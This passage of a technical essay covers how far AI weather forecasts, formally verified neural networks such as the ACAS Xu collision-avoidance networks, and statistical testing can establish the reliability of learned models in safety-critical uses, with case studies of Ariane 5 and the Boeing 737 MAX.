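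In a tropical cyclone, the faster the wind at a given distance from the centre, the more steeply a surface of constant pressure should rise outward. With winds of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, that surface should rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outward. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) checked this balance between wind and pressure in forecasts by FourCastNet, an early learned model. The balance held in the ERA5 reanalysis but failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre in the forecasts.

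Newer models have learned at least a simpler relationship, that storms with lower pressure have stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues measured rank correlations between pressure and wind speed of −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

Smoothing comes from training a model to minimize squared error. Suppose a heatwave is equally likely to reach a city, bringing 42°C, or just miss it, leaving the city at 36°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, which is wrong in both cases. If the city's record is 40°C, this forecast shows no new record, although the chance of one is 50%. An ensemble avoids the problem because about half its members should forecast 42°C.

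Ensembles can still underestimate extremes if their training data do. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 forecast peak winds that were too weak. Alet and colleagues corrected much of this weakness by adding the cyclone records to the training data, without adding physics to the model. In forecasts three days ahead, their model's error in maximum wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised US hurricane model with a much finer grid.

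### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained five FourCastNet networks on each of five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, then tested all 25 on storms from 2018 to 2023. A cyclone is stronger when its central pressure is lower. ERA5 understates the strength of storms, so in its data 988 hPa roughly marks Category 3 and 970 hPa marks Category 5, the highest category.

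| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% removed, keeping strong cyclones | About the same |
| All tropical pressures below 988 hPa removed (25% of the data) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from the western Pacific only | Often below 970 hPa there |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | Often below 970 hPa there |

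When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, the networks in the third row wrongly predicted that it would weaken. The random removal shows that they didn't fail just because they had less data. Their training data still included mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but those storms get their energy differently and didn't help.

The last two rows are more encouraging. Networks trained without one ocean basin's strong cyclones could partly forecast them using what they had learned from other basins. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

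The failure would have been hard to notice in advance. The networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the strongest ones. A forecaster using them for Hurricane Lee in 2023 would have expected a Category 3 storm, but Lee reached Category 5. The spread of the ensemble would not have warned the forecaster either, because all the forecasts put the storm's pressure above 980 hPa.

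This experiment tested one kind of extreme and one older model that produces single forecasts. Sun and colleagues expect similar limits in other models because those models learn in much the same way, but repeating the experiment with them would be very expensive. The real training data include Category 5 storms, so the concern raised by the result applies to storms stronger than any in the record.

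### Record rain, heat, cold and wind

In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 millimetres of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The highest amount in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute the two successes to training on similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They call this translocation, and they found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those other storms, so the explanation is less certain than the result for cyclones. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

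Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested many more events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each time ERA5 broke its 1979–2017 record for that location and month. The learned models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather mostly beat ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast on ordinary weather, but the physics-based forecast was better on all three kinds of record at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped.

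Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair, because GraphCast estimates the average of possible outcomes, while the physics-based forecast is one possible outcome and can therefore be extreme. They compared ensembles instead, on heat over land in 2022. The table gives results for heat records.

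| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records ÷ expected records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast (operational version) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The last column shows how well calibrated the forecasts were three days ahead, with 1 being ideal. The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records. The statistical correction, which uses past errors to adjust the ensemble's average and spread, made it predict too many. The learned ensembles were close to ideal.

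These figures use ECMWF's own analyses as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the learned models lost much of their advantage and were worse on some measures. The two datasets differ on which events were records. ERA5 had 622,799 and the analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models again did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although about half the station records were hotter than every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

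Wessel and colleagues give good evidence that learned ensembles are better at forecasting record heat, but they cover only one year and don't examine record cold or wind. Their results don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a record for one place and month can be ordinary weather somewhere else, and a model may forecast it by translocation. Heat or wind beyond anything in the global training data is a more severe distribution shift, and neither study of records tests it separately.

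### Running both kinds of model

ECMWF kept running the IFS alongside AIFS after AIFS began to outperform it, so forecasters can compare the two. If a learned model wrongly weakened a hurricane, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, its forecast would differ from the physics-based one. The difference would not show which forecast was right (for Isaias, it was the learned model's), but forecasters would know to look more closely.

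ECMWF also runs new versions of IFS and AIFS alongside the old ones before replacing them. According to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026), users could receive test forecasts from the new IFS from 18 February 2026, almost three months before it replaced the old one.

Averaging the two kinds of forecast helps when their errors differ. If two forecasts are unbiased and have the same typical error σ, and their errors have correlation c, the typical error of the average is:

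σ × √((1 + c)/2)

If the errors of two equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts reduces the error by 2.5%. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging reduces it by 13%. Alet and colleagues found that their learned model's errors were often less correlated with those of physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors were with each other. Adding the learned model to the Hurricane Center's usual averages, with weights tuned on earlier storms, cut errors in position by an average of 28% and errors in wind speed by 6%. For wind speed more than a few days ahead, the existing average was better than the learned model alone, so the older models are still useful.

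Learned and physics-based weather models aren't fully independent. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, and its physics-based model, the IFS, both start from ECMWF analyses, so a bad analysis could cause errors in both forecasts. Forecasters can reduce this risk by consulting models from other centres that make their own analyses.

Human forecasters still issue the warnings. At the Hurricane Center, they compare the models with each other and with the latest observations before publishing an official forecast. Their judgment doesn't necessarily make the predicted path more accurate. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by September, DeepMind's model had smaller position errors that season than the official forecasts. But forecasters can reject an implausible output, and they decide when the risk justifies a warning.

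### What daily feedback can check

Weather services can check their forecasts against observations every day, at thousands of places. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain on 1,000 independent occasions and it rains on 360 of them. The expected total is 300, and chance alone would typically shift it by about 14, so the forecasters can be confident that the model is badly calibrated. They can correct its probabilities, retrain it or rely on the IFS in the meantime, all without an explanation of its weights. An aircraft maker can't wait to count catastrophic failures in the same way, because they should almost never happen.

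Extreme storms are rare. Sun and colleagues had only 20 Category 5 storms from six years of ERA5, and the missing training data did not show in their networks' everyday scores. A weather service could therefore verify a model daily for years without learning how well it would forecast a cyclone stronger than any on record.

Researchers can create artificial test cases for storms a learned model has never seen. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm instead followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. A weather service could compare how learned and physics-based models forecast storms like this, but no observations exist to show which forecast is right.

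## What can be proved about a trained network?

A mathematical proof about a network can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody has recorded. But someone first has to write down what the network should do there, which is easiest when the network imitates an existing algorithm.

### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it compares the aircraft's position and speed with those of a nearby intruder and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. The designers calculated the advisories in advance by dynamic programming, which starts from the possible outcomes of an encounter and works backwards to find the best action at each earlier moment.

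*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table that stores a score for each of five advisories in 120 million situations. Even after the designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics.

Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the scores. It took 50 times as long to run as the table and chose a different advisory in 2% of situations. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs at a time, so the system was slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters with the networks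 and 1.47 with the table, but the networks reversed the direction of a turn a little more often.

Engineers can compare the networks with the table in all 120 million situations. But real encounters fall between those situations, where a network could in principle output anything, and simulations sample only some of those encounters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the table without a network. The networks have nevertheless become a standard test for verification methods. The versions researchers usually verify have six layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 parameters each.

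### Splitting a network into linear cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of these networks. Their neurons, like those of the altitude-hold network, are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero unless their input is positive. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once a program assumes which side each neuron's input is on, the whole network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can search for violations of the property.

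Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x + 0.5)
b = max(0, 2x)
y = a − b

Let y be the score for "clear of conflict", and suppose a turn always scores 0.6 and the network gives the advisory with the highest score. To prove that the network always advises a turn, a program searches each of four cases for an input that makes y 0.6 or more.

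| Neuron a | Neuron b | Range of x | Output y | Can y reach 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 to 1 | 0.5 − x | No, x would have to be −0.1 or less |
| On | Off | −0.5 to 0 | x + 0.5 | No, x would have to be 0.1 or more |
| Off | On | None | None | No, the case is impossible |
| Off | Off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 | No |

The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If a turn scored only 0.4, the program would find a counterexample in the second case, such as x = 0, where y is 0.5.

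With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Reluplex avoids most of the cases in practice. It first solves the linear constraints while letting neurons break the ReLU rule, then repairs the neurons one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each neuron's input, because a neuron whose input is always positive or always negative needs no split. Often, only about 10% of the neurons had to be split.

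The team checked ten properties. One was that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This held for all 42 networks they tested, and the proofs took about eight hours in total. In another check, they found an input for which a network's advisory was inconsistent with the table, confirming a problem already seen in simulations.

### Bounding the output before splitting

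Newer programs calculate bounds on the output before they split anything. The simplest method follows the range of each neuron through the network. In the example, a lies between 0 and 1.5 and b between 0 and 2, so y can't exceed 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.6, because it combines the largest a, which requires x = 1, with the smallest b, which requires x to be zero or negative.

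Linear bound propagation gives tighter results because it keeps track of x. Neuron a never rises above the straight line that joins its values at x = −1 and x = 1. Neuron b never falls below a line through zero with any slope c between 0 and 2. This gives:

a ≤ 0.75x + 0.75
b ≥ cx
y ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − c)x

With c = 0, the highest possible y is still 1.5. With c = 0.75, x drops out and the bound falls to 0.75.

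Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the program splits neuron b into its two cases. If x is positive, y is exactly 0.5 − x, which is less than 0.5. If x is negative, b is zero and a can't exceed 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the proof needs two cases instead of four. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, splits only the cases whose bounds are still too loose.

The leading program of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, which ranked first of 13 entrants in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The alpha part adjusts slopes like c to make the bound as tight as possible. The beta part adds each split's condition, such as x ≥ 0, to the bound calculation. A graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

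### Sizes and times in 2026

In the competition, three programs settled all 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, most within a few seconds. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours to prove that one network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. A program called Vibecheck proved it in 8.4 seconds. Reluplex also ran out of time before determining whether another network could advise a strong turn when the vertical separation was large. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find an input that produces this advice. Faster hardware accounts for some of this improvement.

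The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and on image classifiers.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per check | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
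| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The transformers contain more complicated operations than the other networks, and some of the VGG-16 checks allow changes to only a single pixel. The organisers of the three middle tests also removed images that were easy to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a remaining challenge.

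Verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants, including alpha-beta-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed until another program finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require every program to output a proof that other software can check. This would also reduce the need to trust whoever wrote the program. Vibecheck, which came second and gave no wrong answers in the main competition, is largely the work of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8.

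### Collisions that the proofs missed

The ACAS Xu properties cover a single advisory from a single network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tested this whole loop under favourable assumptions. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every advisory immediately.

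They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid and started from every possible collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Then they worked backwards one second at a time, running the networks to find which earlier states would have led there. If they could trace a collision back to a state where the aircraft were still outside the system's range of 10 nautical miles, the system had failed to prevent it.

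The search usually found such a collision in less than a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed examples by replaying them without the rounding. In one, an intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the aircraft back into it. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The angle the network receives jumps from −180° to 180° at that position, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

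Random simulations would rarely find these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven collisions. However, the networks were early prototypes. Bak and Tran also did not search the original table in the same way, so some of the collisions may come from the table's advisories, which the networks learned to copy.

Bak and Tran proved a narrower claim. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs to the grid, no collision occurs under the same assumptions. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, but engineers could build the rounding into the real system, usually with a small loss in performance. The networks would then act like a large lookup table, which a program can check entry by entry however large the networks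 are.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the answer is 0 if the computer does the addition first, because it can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

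In the two-neuron example, the gap between the highest y, 0.5, and the turn's score, 0.6, is much larger than any rounding error. If the turn scored 0.50000001, the proof would still hold in exact arithmetic. But a computer using single precision would store that score as 0.5, and at x = 0 the two advisories would tie.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that exploit such rounding errors and found some that violated properties a verification program had supposedly proved. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, or by using a verification program that accounts for rounding in its bounds. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, can account for rounding on ordinary processors, but not every program can.

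### Writing down what the network should do

Most of the properties that researchers verify have the same form, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains:

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

Here f is the network, P describes a set of inputs and Q is the requirement on the output. One Reluplex property is that a network should advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write P as a range for each. Q is also a set of inequalities, since the strong right turn must score better than each of the other four advisories.

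Even a property that engineers can write down may be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was distant and much slower. They found that it could in 35 of the networks, but this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property.

Nobody knows how to write "this image contains a pedestrian" as inequalities. A 64 × 64 pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and many of them change when a pedestrian turns around or puts on a coat. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if people could define correctness this precisely, they probably wouldn't need a neural network.

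Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They start with an image x that the network labels correctly, and try to prove that small changes never alter the label:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, then label(x′) = label(x)

If ε is 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian therefore covers slightly altered copies of it, but not the same pedestrian in another pose or at dusk. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), verification research still concentrates on proofs of this kind.

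Some tests use more realistic but still very small changes. One in the 2026 competition covers slight movements of a robot's camera, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the label stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Its developers connected it to a network that generates the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that represent the surroundings. A verification program can then work with ranges of these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The resulting proof covers every image the second network can generate within those ranges, but a real camera may record scenes that the network never generates.

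### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a program has proved that no allowed change to the image alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that developers trained to make such proofs possible. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

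| Test images | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so developers give up a lot of ordinary accuracy to make a network provable. The certified figures are minimums, because alpha-beta-CROWN stopped after 1,000 seconds per image. On a wider version of the first network, it certified 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the wider network may be more robust than the first, though the program could not prove it.

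Uncertified networks do much better against known attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that the best one keeps 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about twice the certified figure for changes of 8/255. The gap may come partly from weak proofs and partly from attacks that nobody has found yet. Certified accuracy is improving slowly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best results for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

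For larger images, researchers often use randomised smoothing. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common label. If that label is more common than any other by a large enough margin, a small change to the original image can't alter the result. The guarantee is normally statistical, because the program can try only a limited number of noisy copies.

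*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports ordinary accuracy of up to 72.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified accuracy of 32.7% for changes with a total size of 1.5. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of 1.5 spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture alters each colour value by only about one level out of 255.

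### Recovering the altitude-hold bound

The altitude-hold network from the first section is a good candidate for proof. It is small, and engineers can compare it with the formula it replaced. Suppose a verification program proves that, for every input in the operational domain, the network's climb command is within 0.5 feet per second of k × error. In air sinking at w feet per second, the aircraft then settles with an error of at most:

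(w + 0.5) / k

With k = 0.1, a push of 2 feet per second causes an error of at most 25 feet, compared with 20 feet for the formula. The aircraft stays within its 65-foot limit for any push up to 6 feet per second, compared with 6.5 feet per second with the formula. The engineers again have a limit on the worst-case error, without having explained any of the network's 2,901 weights and constants.

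The engineers have recovered assurance only for the property and range of inputs they stated. The calculation still depends on the formula's assumptions about the aircraft and its altimeter. The proof also limits how much the network can improve on the formula, because its commands never differ from the formula's by more than 0.5 feet per second. A network trained to fly better in mountain waves might have to differ by more, and the engineers would then need another property to prove.

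## Can enough testing make up for a missing explanation?

Engineers can prove only the properties they can write down, and they can't write down much of what a learned model does. Heavy testing can make up for not knowing why the model works where occasional failures are tolerable. But showing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Engineered software would need equally long tests, so confidence in it has always depended on knowledge of its design, which developers of learned models mostly lack.

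### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen no failures can find the value of p at which they would be this lucky only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting upper limit, 3/n, the rule of three. After 3,000 landings without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 landings. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

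To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance has hardly changed, since the death rate in 2025 was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human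 driver by the end of June 2026, though they had some serious crashes.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a very safe car will eventually be in a fatal crash. If the car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. That would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Testing is therefore practical for common failures but not for rare ones.

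### Why testing falls short for any software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli, and another pair of researchers that same year, examined whether software developers could avoid such long tests.

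Developers could instead extrapolate from the failure rate, which tends to fall each time they fix a bug. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after one fix and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

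Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

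Testers could easily miss such a link between the versions. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Testers who took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

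Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines what people believed before a test with its results. For someone who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but need to expect a million hours without a failure, they must have good reasons to expect almost that many before the test begins.

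For engineered software, those reasons come from the design. The program may be simple, differ only slightly from one with a long record, or keep its safety functions separate from the rest. Engineers can also trace its code to requirements. Developers of a learned model can rarely make these arguments, partly because they can't predict how a small change in the training data will alter its behaviour. They can prove some properties, as with ACAS Xu, but otherwise they depend on test results, which can't support such high confidence.

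These limits matter less if a system can tolerate a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, testers can support that figure with 30,000 demands without a failure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

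### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The evidence behind design arguments is weak too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that the practices recommended in safety standards make software more reliable. Nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The good safety record of airliners doesn't show which of the many required practices are responsible for it. Two well-known failures also show that careful engineering can miss basic mistakes.

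On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software reused from Ariane 4 in the rocket's navigation units. One function, which Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off, converted a measure of horizontal motion into an integer. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert. The software then shut down the processor. The backup unit ran the same software and shut down at almost the same moment.

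Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They believed the other three could never grow too large. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements, so nobody checked that belief against the new rocket's flight path. The shutdown followed the specification, which was written for random hardware faults, where a healthy backup can take over.

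Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Their flight control software included MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, a single sensor gave false readings and MCAS activated repeatedly. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within seconds, and had rated this failure in normal flight as major instead of catastrophic. The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe therefore didn't apply, so MCAS was allowed to rely on one sensor.

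Ariane's code contained a fault, but it was harmless on the flight path the software was written for. MCAS's code matched its requirements, so even perfect structural coverage would not have revealed the problem. In both cases, engineers had checked the code against the requirements better than they had checked the requirements against real conditions. Learned models have the same problem, because people still have to decide what the system should do, which sensors it should use and how bad a failure would be.

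These failures strengthen the case for realistic tests, even if they can't establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's flight would have exposed the fault. The full-flight simulations had used software in place of the real navigation units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends complete simulations of each mission with as much real equipment as possible.

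Knowledge of the design also helped engineers find and repair the faults. The Ariane investigators read the memory of the recovered navigation units, identified the variable and reproduced the failure in simulation. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. After a similar accident with a learned model, investigators might reproduce the bad output but not find a part of the network they could repair.

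### Generalisation bounds

Statisticians have developed several ways to get more from limited tests without explaining the model. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can be on new data than on the data its developers already have, provided that both come from the same distribution. If the developers kept n independent examples out of training, one such bound is:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

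Here δ is the allowed probability that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so a model that got 2% of the examples wrong has a true error rate of at most 3.2%. This bound is useful for a photo classifier but far too loose for a flight control system.

Bounds based on the training data are looser still. Training selects the network that fits those data best, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are N of them, the bound becomes:

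true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The altitude-hold network from the first section has 2,901 weights and constants. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2⁹²⁸³² possible networks, and ln N is about 64,000. With 10,000 training examples, the added term is 179 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. With a million examples it is 18 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 320 million examples.

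Researchers can tighten the bound by showing that a simpler network works equally well. If the altitude-hold network needed only 4 bits per weight, the added term for a million examples would fall from 18 points to 6. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has started researching such guarantees.

All these figures assume independent examples. A flight recorder taking ten readings a second collects a million in 28 hours, but neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so the million readings provide much less evidence than a million separate situations would.

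### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each output of a finished model. Developers run the model on n new examples, sort the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest, and use the error in this position as the margin:

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The true value then falls within the margin with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 examples and α at 5%, the margin is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 40 feet, the developers can allow 40 feet on either side of every prediction and expect that range to contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

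The method works because, if the next case comes from the same source as the examples, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Developers don't have to understand the network or assume that its errors follow a normal distribution. Satellite navigation equipment does rely on that assumption when it multiplies a standard deviation by 5.33 to calculate a protection level.

Conformal prediction can't provide very high confidence from a small sample. For the satellite-guided approach described earlier, the position error is allowed to exceed its limit without warning only about twice in ten million approaches. With fewer than about 5 million independent examples, the formula calls for an error ranked beyond the largest one in the sample, so the only margin it can guarantee is infinite.

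Like calibration, the guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so it can hide much worse performance in mountain waves.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, which few could justify. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a limited belief about the failure rate, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that belief.

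Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that a system has no dangerous fault at all, and they want to show that its failure rate is no higher than b. In the worst case, the remaining probability all belongs to a failure rate just above b, because that is the unacceptable rate that tests are least likely to expose. After n trials without a failure, their confidence that the system is acceptable is at least:

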